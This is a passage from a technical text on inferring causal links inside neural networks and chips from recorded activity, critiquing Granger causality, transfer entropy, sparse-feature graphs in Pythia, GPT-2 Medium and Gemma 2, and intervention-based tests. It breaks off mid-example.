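Patching, gradients and weight products all require access to a network's internals. Neuroscientists rarely have that kind of access to a brain, so they often infer connections from timing. If activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, they take this as evidence that the first region influences the second. Researchers have tried similar reasoning on a microprocessor and a small language model, where they can compare the inferred connections with the actual ones.

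### Granger causality and transfer entropy

The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test. To ask whether a series X influences a series Y, a researcher fits two regressions:

without X: Yₜ = Σ aₖ Yₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

with X: Yₜ = Σ cₖ Yₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖ Xₜ₋ₖ + rₜ

The sums run over the last p time steps. X Granger-causes Y if the second regression predicts Y significantly better than the first. One measure of the improvement is ln(var e / var r), which is zero when X's past does not improve the prediction made from Y's past alone.

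The conditional version adds the past of every other recorded series to both regressions, so they differ only in whether they include X, as *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) explains. This can remove links that come from a shared cause. Suppose z affects x after one step and y after two:

xₜ = zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

yₜ = zₜ₋₂ + wₜ

Let z, u and w be independent noise with variance 1. The past of y doesn't help to predict y, so the first regression leaves a variance of 2. Adding the previous value of x reduces it to 1.5, and the measure is ln(2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.29, although changing x would never change y. Including the past of z in both regressions leaves each with a variance of 1 and removes the false link, but the link stays if nobody records z. Exact copies cause the same problem as they do for PC, because a copy of x in the conditioning set makes x redundant.

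Rhythms can also make the test give wrong results. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes work by Kispersky and colleagues on the crab's pyloric network, a small, well-mapped circuit. When a model of the circuit fired irregularly, Granger causality correctly found a link from one group of neurons, PD, to another, PY. When the model produced its natural rhythm, the analysis found a link from PY to PD, which doesn't exist. In a repeating cycle, each group is active both before and after the other, so timing is weak evidence of direction.

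Transfer entropy replaces the regressions with information theory:

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y)

The right-hand side is the average reduction in uncertainty about Yₜ from learning X's past when Y's past is already known. Transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality for Gaussian variables, but it also detects nonlinear dependence. If x is a series of fair coin flips and yₜ is the XOR of xₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₁, a linear regression gives x a weight of zero, while the transfer entropy is one bit, the maximum for a binary variable. Causation entropy extends the measure by also conditioning on other possible causes, and *CausationEntropy* (2026) describes transfer entropy as the special case without them.

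Neither measure shows what would happen if someone changed X. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), Judea Pearl places Granger causality on the lowest rung of his causal hierarchy, which covers associations but not interventions.

### Layers in place of time

In a transformer, either the order of the layers or the order of the tokens could stand in for time. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, an entry in an online catalogue of interpretability tests, uses layers. It tests whether an earlier attention head improves the prediction of a later one beyond what the later head's own past predicts, and it takes that past to be the activation of the same-numbered head one layer before. But head 5 of layer 7 and head 5 of layer 8 have separate weights and share only a number, so one is not the past of the other.

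A companion entry, *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, avoids this problem by conditioning on all the other components that could influence the target. But if those components include the token embeddings and everything computed before X, they determine X exactly, so the transfer entropy from X to any later component is zero. Positive values can arise only if the conditioning set is incomplete or the estimate is imprecise. Both entries describe procedures without reporting results, and both recommend checking any links by intervention. *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025) also proposes using transfer entropy to map information flows between a transformer's components.

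Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured how much each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B wrote to the residual stream at each token. They regard shared input as the main source of misleading correlations, so to reduce its effect they removed the part of each head's activity that followed the overall size of the stream. They then correlated what remained across heads. In this model, groups of four heads share the matrices that compute keys and values. The average size of the correlation was 0.36 within these groups and 0.18 between heads of different groups in the same layer. The recordings therefore reflect the architecture, but heads in the same layer don't feed one another, so these correlations come from shared weights and inputs and do not indicate edges.

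### Granger links in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from this gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran the simulator for ten seconds on each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

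For the Granger analysis, they imitated recordings of local brain activity by adding up transistor switching around each of five locations, giving less weight to more distant transistors, and smoothing the totals over time. The locations were two parts of the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, as well as the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. They then computed conditional Granger causality using 20 past steps, a number they chose with a standard statistical criterion.

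| Result of the analysis | Actual circuit |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
| The decoder affects the registers | Not rated by Jonas and Kording, but decoder signals do control the registers |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't affect the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, it does |

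Jonas and Kording don't trace the errors to particular causes, but their set-up suggests some. The chip's clock drives activity everywhere and was not among the five series, so it could create a false link between the parts of the decoder. The weighted sums also mix signals from neighbouring regions. The regression may have missed the link in Pitfall because the simulation covered only the start of each game, a narrow range of behaviour, and a regression cannot detect a connection that the chip hardly uses during the recording.

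The correct links reveal little about how the processor works. An engineer explains the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a register or sends out a signal, using adders built from logic gates. An arrow from the registers to the accumulator fits that account, but it would fit many other designs equally well.

### Lesions without an explanation

Interventions don't automatically solve this problem. Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time by fixing each in the "on" state, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

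The 186 transistors are parts of simple, general circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. A researcher who didn't know the design might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would give a different list. The test is causal, but it shows only whether a behaviour involving thousands of operations still occurs. It also examines transistors one at a time, so it reveals no edges and would miss any part with a working backup.

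Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Activation patching similarly compares two prompts that differ only in the information of interest.

Recordings from single transistors were also misleading. The switching rates of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel, which a neuroscientist might take as evidence that those transistors help set brightness. Jonas and Kording examined five of them and knew from the processor's design that none was directly related to brightness.

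They argue that neuroscientists should try their methods on complex engineered systems before relying on them to study brains. On a chip, a researcher can generate as much data as a method needs, make any intervention and compare the answer with the design. They accept that processors differ from brains in many ways, but a chip should be easier to analyse because it is smaller, deterministic and fully observable. A method that succeeds on a chip might still fail on other systems. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that hand-picked test systems can favour methods that find the simple mechanisms researchers already expect. A trained network may have no equivalent of a chip's adder in a known place.

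### Learning the features and their links together

The chip analysis started with regions that engineers had already named. In a language model, researchers also have to find the variables. Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables and the causal graph among them from data in which the variables are mixed. Its theorems concern identifiability. A model is identifiable if any other model that fits the data perfectly must have the same variables and graph, apart from harmless differences such as the variables' order and scale.

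Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, applied this approach to Pythia-160M, using the order of the tokens as time. They model the activation vector xₜ in one layer at token t as a linear mixture of features zₜ, and each feature as

zₜ,ᵢ = Σ Bᵢⱼ,τ zₜ₋τ,ⱼ + Σ Mᵢⱼ zₜ,ⱼ + εₜ,ᵢ

B contains the effects of features at earlier tokens, up to 20 tokens back in the main experiments, and M contains the effects of other features at the same token. The same-token graph must have no cycles, and the noise terms ε must be independent across features and across tokens.

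Without M, the equation would be a vector autoregression, in which feature j Granger-causes feature i exactly when at least one of its lagged coefficients is not zero, as *Time-varying Parameter Tensor Vector Autoregression* (2025) explains. Adding M changes which links count as lagged. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the first two features follow

z₁,ₜ = 0.4 z₁,ₜ₋₁ + 0.6 z₂,ₜ₋₁ + ε₁,ₜ

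z₂,ₜ = z₂,ₜ₋₁ + 0.2 z₁,ₜ + ε₂,ₜ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives z₁,ₜ₋₁ a coefficient of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the equation for z₂,ₜ. An ordinary Granger regression would therefore find a lagged link from the first feature to the second. In the full model, that link passes through the first feature's current value.

The identifiability result, much of which comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues on a method called IDOL, has four main assumptions:

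- Positive density: given the features at one token, every combination of feature values at the next three is possible, and the density is smooth enough to differentiate three times.
- Sufficient variability: changes in earlier features alter the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- Sparsity: connect any two features that remain dependent given all the others, over three consecutive tokens. No feature may then have a neighbour that is also connected to all its other neighbours.
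- Distinct parents: two features connected at the same token must not have identical sets of causes at earlier tokens.

The first three assumptions identify the features up to order and scale, provided that the fitted model matches the data with as few connections as possible. The fourth is needed to identify the causal graph.

To estimate the model, Song and colleagues train a linear encoder and decoder together with B and M. The encoder's features give an estimate of the noise:

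ε̂ₜ = ẑₜ − M̂ ẑₜ − Σ B̂τ ẑₜ₋τ

Training minimises

Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α ‖ε̂ₜ‖₁ + β (Σ ‖B̂τ‖₁ + ‖M̂‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the third removes weak links. Song and colleagues describe the second as enforcing independent noise, because it corresponds to a model in which every noise term has its own Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape. But the term measures only the size of the prediction errors. Two errors can both be small and still rise and fall together, so a low value is not evidence that the noise is independent.

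### The case for a linear model

Song and colleagues accept that attention and activation functions make a language model nonlinear. They defend the linear version as a simplified summary that people can interpret, and point out that other successful interpretability methods also depend on linear approximations.

They chose a linear model mainly to reduce computation. Nonlinear methods need the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every variable with respect to every other, at each of millions of training steps. With several thousand dimensions, computing it once takes about ten seconds. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another method, iCITRIS, didn't scale beyond 16. In a linear model, the slopes are the entries of B and M, so the model is feasible at a useful size, but it can't detect a link such as XOR.

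On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered features had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true features they were matched to. This score doesn't measure how well the method recovers edges. Song and colleagues show accurate recovery of B and M only in an example with three variables, where they also fixed the order of the same-token effects in advance. The data came from the same linear equation that the method fits, so the experiments show that the estimation can work when the linear model is correct. The noise had a Laplace distribution, whose density isn't smooth at zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover these experiments.

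The next test used real text with patterns chosen in advance. For example, legal documents in the sample began with "APPEALS" and ended with "AFFIRMED". Song and colleagues took the pair of features that responded most to each pattern and divided the pair's coefficient in B by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and then fitted a regression between its features at different tokens.

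| Text | SAE, then regression | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The joint model makes the expected link stand out much more, but part of the difference could come from how the score is calculated. Penalising the size of the coefficients pushes most of them towards zero, which lowers their standard deviation and raises the score of any link that remains. In a matrix for 3,072 features, a single non-zero coefficient would score about 3,072 whatever its size. A regression with the same penalty would be a fairer baseline. The baseline's score is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 20.02 against 2.39 for what appears to be the legal comparison.

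### From "appeals" to "affirmed"

Song and colleagues then trained the model on Pythia-160M's activations for 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. In the main version, which has 3,072 features, one link runs from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed". Other links run from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them (coefficient 0.81) and from words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny" (0.99). Links between features at the same token include one from HTML tags to HTML content (0.16).

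Song and colleagues interpret these links as information flowing through the model. The architecture makes this literally impossible, because features at the same point in one layer cannot affect one another within a forward pass, even across tokens. If an experimenter switched off the "appeals" feature, the "affirmed" feature in the same layer would not change. The correct values of B and M are therefore all zero if they are meant to describe the effects of intervening on the recorded features.

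The links must come from causes outside the recorded features, either in the text or in earlier layers. Judges write "affirmed" after "appeals", which could produce the link by itself, as with "Eiffel" and "Tower". A head in an earlier layer may also carry information about the appeal forward to the later token, which helps the model predict the verdict. That would be a real computation, but we can't tell from the coefficient in B whether the link comes from this computation or from the way judges write.

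The nationality link suggests a broad shared cause. An adjective such as "Japanese" usually comes just before its noun, so a grammatical link should be strongest one or two tokens back. Song and colleagues instead found consistent contributions across the whole 20-token window, as a persistent topic would produce. Suppose a topic u stays constant through a passage, and two features f and g each equal u plus their own independent noise at each token, with u and the noise all having variance 1. A regression of g on the last 20 values of both features gives all 40 values a coefficient of 1/41 (about 0.024). The 20 links from f are false, and including g's own past doesn't remove them.

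Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found independent evidence of such persistence in the same model. They measured how similar a layer's activations are at different tokens, and traced much of the similarity to features that stay active over long stretches of text. Removing the direction of one persistent feature from Pythia-160M's activations reduced the similarity by 12% to 13%, compared with 0.7% for a feature that was active but not persistent. They recalculated the similarity without running the rest of the model, so this didn't test how one token affects another. They also note that there is no general reason to expect such correlations to predict how a transformer responds to a perturbation.

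### Independent noise and other assumptions

Because a transformer is deterministic, ε has to represent whatever the linear equation fails to predict. Much of this comes from the new token. A token such as "Paris" can activate features for cities, capitals and France at once, so their noise terms share a cause. The matrix M can account for some of this dependence, but only by including arrows between features that don't act on one another. Similarly, a topic introduced more than 20 tokens earlier can make the noise at one token depend on the noise at the next.

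Positive density is also hard to combine with a large dictionary. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and the main experiments use 3,072 features. If every combination of feature values were possible, the 768 activation values could not determine all 3,072 feature values. Song and colleagues reply that the features can be recoverable because they are sparse. But if only a few features are ever active together, most combinations never occur and the density isn't positive. A version with 768 features avoids this conflict, but its noise is still dependent.

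The features' meanings are also uncertain. Song and colleagues label feature 2592 as a geographical location in one example, and as "decision", "research", "magazine" and "module" in others. They warn that interpretations can vary between examples. If the labels all describe one trained model, an edge into this feature has no single meaning. In another experiment, they kept the features of an existing Gemma 2 2B SAE and learned only the links, such as one from function definitions to variable definitions. This makes the features easier to compare with other work, but the links again lie within one layer.

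The paper reports no intervention on Pythia-160M. To test "steering vectors", Song and colleagues compare activations for pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", but don't add the vectors to a running model. They find that the differences within a category point in similar directions, with an average correlation above 0.86. To test the legal example, a researcher could patch the representation of "appeals" in an earlier layer and measure the later "affirmed" feature while keeping the text fixed. An effect would indicate that the model carries information from the first token to the second, and patching individual heads could then show which ones carry it.

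Lagged links between features have a better causal basis when a model reads its own earlier answers. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models answer 30 questions over 50 rounds. When answering each question, the model saw only its previous answers to the other 29. They tracked 12 features for symptoms such as guilt and grandiosity, and artificially raised one of them during the first 25 rounds. In Qwen3-32B, related features rose too, and many stayed high after the intervention stopped. Lee and colleagues then inferred a graph with J-PCMCI+, a causal discovery algorithm for time series that can use data from several interventions. Here a feature in one round can affect the same layer in the next, because it changes the answers the model reads next. The edges therefore describe effects that pass through written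 text, and the experiment doesn't identify which components connect the features within a forward pass.

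## Two graphs of sparse features in GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2

Song and colleagues did not check their links by intervention, but two other teams that built graphs from recorded SAE activations reported interventions. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) removed features from equations they had fitted to recordings of GPT-2 Medium (*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed and amplified features inside Gemma 2 2B itself, mostly in groups (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*).

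### A graph within one layer

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. To study how concepts interact inside it during reasoning, Meherab and colleagues gave it 300 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (questions that depend on unstated intermediate facts) and LogiQA (logic). For each question, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens. They trained an SAE on these averages, with 256 features in total and exactly 13 active per question. For each dataset, they then learned a graph over the 64 most frequently active features.

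Let C be a matrix with one row per question and one column per feature, and let Wᵢⱼ be the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. Meherab and colleagues minimised

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂ (tr exp(W ∘ W) − 64)

with λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.05. The first term is the error from predicting each feature as a weighted sum of the others. The second removes weak arrows, and the third penalises cycles. The paper attributes the third term to DAGMA, but it is the trace-exponential penalty of NOTEARS.

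The penalty was between 0.0005 and 0.0006 for the three final graphs, which have 226, 260 and 234 edges. Meherab and colleagues treat this as zero, but the graphs could still contain loops. Two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 add only 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005, to the penalty, and the evaluation counts any weight above 0.01 as an edge.

All 64 features come from the same point in one layer, so the correct graph has no edges, as with Song and colleagues' links. GPT-2 Medium doesn't compute an average over tokens either. An arrow between two features may mean that the same questions mention both topics. The limit of 13 active features adds dependence, because one feature can enter the set only if another leaves.

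The order of the layers also can't determine the direction of the arrows, which may instead depend on the features' units. Suppose x has variance 1, y has variance 4, and their correlation is 0.5. Ignoring the small penalty on the weights, the total squared error is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 for x → y and 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 for y → x, so x → y fits better. Dividing y by 4 reduces its variance to 0.25. The errors are then about 1.19 and 1.00, so the arrow reverses. If both features have variance 1, the two directions fit equally well.

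### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

Meherab and colleagues evaluated the graphs with a measure of their own, the Causal Fidelity Score (CFS). It compares the effect of removing features that the graph presents as influential with the effect of removing random ones. A score of 1 is meant to represent chance. Averaged over the three datasets and five random seeds, the results were:

| How the method chooses features | CFS |
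|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the graph | 5.65 |
| Most variable activations | 3.38 |
| Strongest activations | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

They take this as direct evidence that the graph identifies features with a large causal influence. The formula doesn't support that reading. Call feature j a child of feature i if Wᵢⱼ is above 0.01. The effect of removing feature i is

Δᵢ = average over the children j of ‖(CW)ⱼ with feature i set to zero − (CW)ⱼ‖₁

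and the score averages a ratio over 20 pairs of features:

CFS = average of min(Δ of the chosen feature / max(Δ of the random feature, 0.001), 10)

CW is the fitted model's prediction of the recorded activations. Meherab and colleagues therefore carry out the removal in the fitted model, and GPT-2 Medium doesn't run again. Because the fitted model is linear, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly Wᵢⱼ times the activation of i. Since activations are never negative,

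Δᵢ = (sum of feature i's activations over all questions) × (average weight of the arrows to its children)

The formula multiplies an arrow's weight by the activations, both of which were available before the "intervention", and counts the product as a causal effect even if the arrow is wrong. Meherab and colleagues say they chose layer 12 over deeper layers, where features were more distinct, so that interventions could reach further downstream, but no intervention passes through the later layers.

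The comparison with random features creates a second problem. The chosen features are those with the most children, whereas a random feature may have none. Its Δ is then zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001, so any chosen feature with a Δ of at least 0.01 gets the maximum ratio of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs reach this cap because the random feature had no children. They call their score a lower bound because the cap can only reduce a ratio, but without the floor of 0.001 those ratios would be undefined.

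The score could be 5.65 even if the chosen features had no larger effects than other features with children. If 51.7% of the random features have no children and all the other pairs have a ratio of 1, the score is 0.517 × 10 + 0.483 × 1 = 5.65. Meherab and colleagues suggest drawing the random features only from those with children. That would remove this problem but still wouldn't test GPT-2 Medium.

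The baselines are at a disadvantage for the same reason. A feature with strong or variable activations may have no children in the graph, and then its Δ is zero however much it matters to the model. The differences between methods are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but this only shows that they recur across seeds and datasets.

The random baseline is also hard to reconcile with the formula. It is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, although each has its own graph. If half of the features had no children, a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature with children to one without. Those pairs alone would typically contribute 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to the average.

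### A wrong graph with a high score

A small invented example shows how far the score can mislead. Features B, C, D and E in an early layer each drive feature A in a later one. Each feature's activations add up to 100 and every arrow has a weight of 0.2, so any feature with children has Δ = 100 × 0.2 = 20. For simplicity, we compare one chosen feature with a random one drawn from all five.

In the correct graph, B, C, D and E tie for the most children, so the chosen feature is one of them. The random feature is A with probability 1/5, in which case the ratio is capped at 10. Otherwise the ratio is 1. The expected score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

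If every arrow is reversed, the chosen feature is A, and the random feature has no children unless it is also A. The expected score is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The reversed graph scores almost three times as high as the correct one because all its arrows start from A.

Meherab and colleagues report two checks that bear on this, but both results could arise because fewer features lack children. A random graph scored close to chance. If it spreads its arrows evenly, with each possible arrow present 5.5% of the time as in the ARC-Challenge graph, only about 3% of its features would have no children. Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score from about 5.7 to 4.2, perhaps because allowing cycles gave children to features that would otherwise have none.

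LogiQA had the highest score, 5.77, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to its cleaner deductive structure. But by their own count, the LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores the context in a separate field. If GPT-2 Medium read only those prompts, it had almost no text to reason about.

Meherab and colleagues list several limitations. Their model is linear, although transformers are not. They used one layer of one small model, and their baselines are simplified. For example, a baseline based on activation variance stands in for ROME, a method for locating facts that involves corrupting the input and rerunning the model. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence. They don't list as a limitation that they never intervened on GPT-2 Medium.

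### Coactivation graphs in Gemma 2

Deng and colleagues built a separate graph for each prompt. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then asks for the capital of China. They ran each prompt through Gemma 2 2B and encoded the residual stream at every layer with Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs. They kept a feature if it was among the five most active at any token, and joined two features in adjacent layers with an edge if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. Finally, they dropped features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus and split what remained into connected components, which are groups of features linked by edges.

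The prompt about China has only about 30 tokens. If two features are both active only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, however strong each one is. Features that survive the 1% filter will often be active on just one or two tokens, so an edge may indicate little more than two features responding to the same word.

This is still a sensible way to collect features for one concept. Deng and colleagues found that the component for China was the same in prompts about its capital and its currency. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and some covered nearly all layers. Components for relations, such as "capital of", were mostly in later layers.

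### Changing the model's answers

Unlike Meherab and colleagues, Deng and colleagues tested their components in the language model. Before any change, Gemma 2 2B assigned "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the completion of the prompt about China's capital. When they set the features in the China component to zero, the most likely answers became other capitals, "Madrid" (39%) and "Warsaw" (10%). When they removed the capital component instead, the most likely next tokens were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all with low probabilities.

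They then removed the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, and the model answered a question about China's main language with "English", the official language of Nigeria, at a probability of 71%. They made the same kind of swap for relations, and for a concept and a relation together. The questions were worded differently from the prompts that the components came from.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
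|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model gave the answer that fits the amplified components. The larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar results on country facts (93%, 97% and 92%). In the verb task, the model had to give a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter. Changing the relation to the first letter worked in 81% of trials, but changing it to the synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent such relations better than these groups of features do.

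Several choices make the results somewhat optimistic. Deng and colleagues selected the components by hand, with a different procedure for each task. They also chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate on the trials they report. On country facts, changing the relation worked in 93% of trials at the best strength and 60% at a quarter of that strength, although success stayed above 80% over a fairly wide range of strengths. While editing features, they also replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's output, so the edited runs also lost the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

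The components were fairly specific for two of the three tasks. Removing country components left accuracy at 100% on the verb task and 93% on translation. Removing verb components was more disruptive, lowering accuracy on country facts to 73%.

These interventions could have failed, and many did on the verb task, so their results are evidence about Gemma 2 2B. The Causal Fidelity Score cannot provide such evidence about GPT-2 Medium.

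### Testing a group does not test its edges

In these experiments, the edges only determine which features belong to a component. Deng and colleagues then remove or amplify all the features in that component. A different set of edges that grouped the same features together would lead to the same interventions and success rates.

For comparison, they found, for each country and relation, the one feature whose removal changed the output most, then repeated the country facts experiment with only those features. The success rate fell from 96%, 93% and 90% to 83%, 83% and 75%. Single features, with no edges, therefore produced most of the effect. The rest could come from having more features about the same country, whether or not those features affect one another.

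A stronger control would compare each component with equally active features that the graph doesn't link. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used similar controls to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its experiments removed a selected set of features and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features activate. They also added the original reconstruction error back, so only the selected features changed. For the China component, the controls could be other features that are active on the token "China". If those worked just as well, the correlations would only have found features active on the right word.

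Even a correlation that holds across many prompts has several possible explanations. Take a feature in layer 8 and a feature in layer 9 that are always active on "China":

| Why the two features correlate | Layer-9 feature after removing the layer-8 feature |
|---|---|
| The residual stream carries the same direction forward | Turns off, though layer 9 has computed nothing new |
| Attention or the MLP in layer 9 computes the second from the first | Turns off or weakens |
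| Both depend on the token through separate routes | Stays the same |

The first case is common. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, correlated SAE features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. One chain of features for panic and fear ran from layer 0 into layer 6, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, fewer than half of the features in a layer had a match in the next layer, and only about a fifth did in later layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that the activations of adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, so such chains may be at least as common in Gemma 2 2B.

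An edge between carried features is real in the interventional sense, since removing the first feature also removes the second. But a chain of 20 such edges describes one direction that the network leaves unchanged for 20 layers. Deng and colleagues remove a component's features at every layer in the same run, so their experiments can't distinguish such a chain from 20 steps of computation, or from 20 features that each respond to the token separately.

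### Testing one edge at a time

To test an edge in a coactivation graph, an experimenter would run the prompt, subtract the layer-8 feature's contribution from the residual stream while keeping the reconstruction error, recompute layer 9, and measure the change in the feature at the other end of the edge. Repeating this for a sample of edges and a sample of unlinked pairs would show how many edges are false and how many real edges the graph lacks.

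Balcells and colleagues ran a test like this on their correlation graph. They divided feature pairs into ten bands by strength of correlation and sampled ten pairs per band for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers. They removed the earlier feature in each pair, restored the reconstruction error and measured the change in the later feature. The average effect rose with the correlation, but they considered the relationship weak and advised treating the graph as mainly correlational. Because they removed one feature at a time, the test would miss an edge if a second feature could keep the later one active.

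A further measurement can separate what the residual stream carries from what a layer adds. Droste and colleagues encode the stream after a layer twice with the same SAE, once as it is and once without the output of that layer's MLP:

change due to the MLP = E(r) − E(r − m)

Here r is the residual stream after the layer, m is the MLP's output and E is the SAE's encoder, including its selection of active features. If the stream just carries a feature forward, the change is zero. A large change means that the MLP created, strengthened or suppressed the feature.

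They also tested edges from the residual stream into the MLP. In Pythia-160M, they took the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of a feature in the stream after layer 7 and a feature in layer 8's MLP output. Removing the stream feature changed the MLP feature by at least two of its standard deviations in 91.9% of the pairs, and the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations. The MLP's output isn't a continuation of the stream, so these effects can't be explained by the stream simply carrying a feature forward. But the threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. A feature with an activation of 1 on one token in a thousand, and 0 elsewhere, has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so switching it off is a change of about 32 standard deviations.

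The type of SAE also matters for such a test. With a TopK rule, like the one Meherab and colleagues used, removing one feature usually changes which others the next layer's SAE selects. Li found that reducing a feature by 10% instead changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases. The Gemma Scope SAEs give each feature its own threshold, so selecting one feature doesn't exclude another.

Even if the edges between adjacent layers were correct, a path across several layers might not be. Li predicted how an intervention would change one layer's features, converted the prediction back into activations, and used those to predict the next layer's features. The standard attribution graph had an error of 0.884, on a scale where predicting no change gives 1. Predicting across both layers without converting to features in between gave an error of 0.053. The conversion discards the change in the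 reconstruction error, which also affects the next layer. A component that runs from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B to the last may therefore miss much of the effect of its early features on its late ones.

Single-feature tests are feasible on a large scale. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes a test that removed 4,065 layer 5 features, one at a time, from a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. The test measured the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17 across 20 cells and found 1.39 million edges that passed the study's thresholds, an average of 343 per removed feature. These edges represent total effects rather than direct effects.

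Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared edges of this kind with a coactivation graph for the same model, Geneformer. Between 91% and 95% of the features that changed after a removal were also targets in the coactivation graph, and Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But the coactivation graph had arrows to nearly every feature in the later layer:

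| Layers | Share of all 4,608 features that are coactivation targets | Share of features affected by removal that are coactivation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Features picked at random would have overlapped almost as much. The two graphs also had no source features in common, so comparing them doesn't test any of the coactivation edges. The sources differed because Kendiukhov chose the ones to remove by how well their biological function was understood, and the ones for the coactivation graph by how often they were active.

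## Sparse regression tested on transformers with known circuits

Nobody knows the true feature graph of GPT-2 Medium or Gemma 2, so researchers can't score an inferred graph edge by edge. Yin and colleagues therefore tested CircuitLasso on small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. CircuitLasso uses only recorded activations, so its scores show how much of a true graph an observational method can recover, at least in a very small network.

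### One regression per location

CircuitLasso starts from an objective like that of NOTEARS:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁, where A contains no cycles

X has one row per unit and one column per prompt, and each entry is the unit's activation averaged over the prompt's tokens. A[i, j] is the weight of the arrow from unit i to unit j. Ruling out cycles usually takes the most compute, but CircuitLasso avoids this step by allowing only arrows that follow the network's order of computation.

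The problem then splits into separate regressions, each of which predicts the units at one location from all the units at earlier locations. Each regression is a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. The penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights become the edges. When the variables are whole components, such as attention heads, A has a block of weights for each pair of components, and the paper doesn't specify how large a block must be to count as an edge.

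Take one feature from each of three successive layers:

m = x + e

y = 2m

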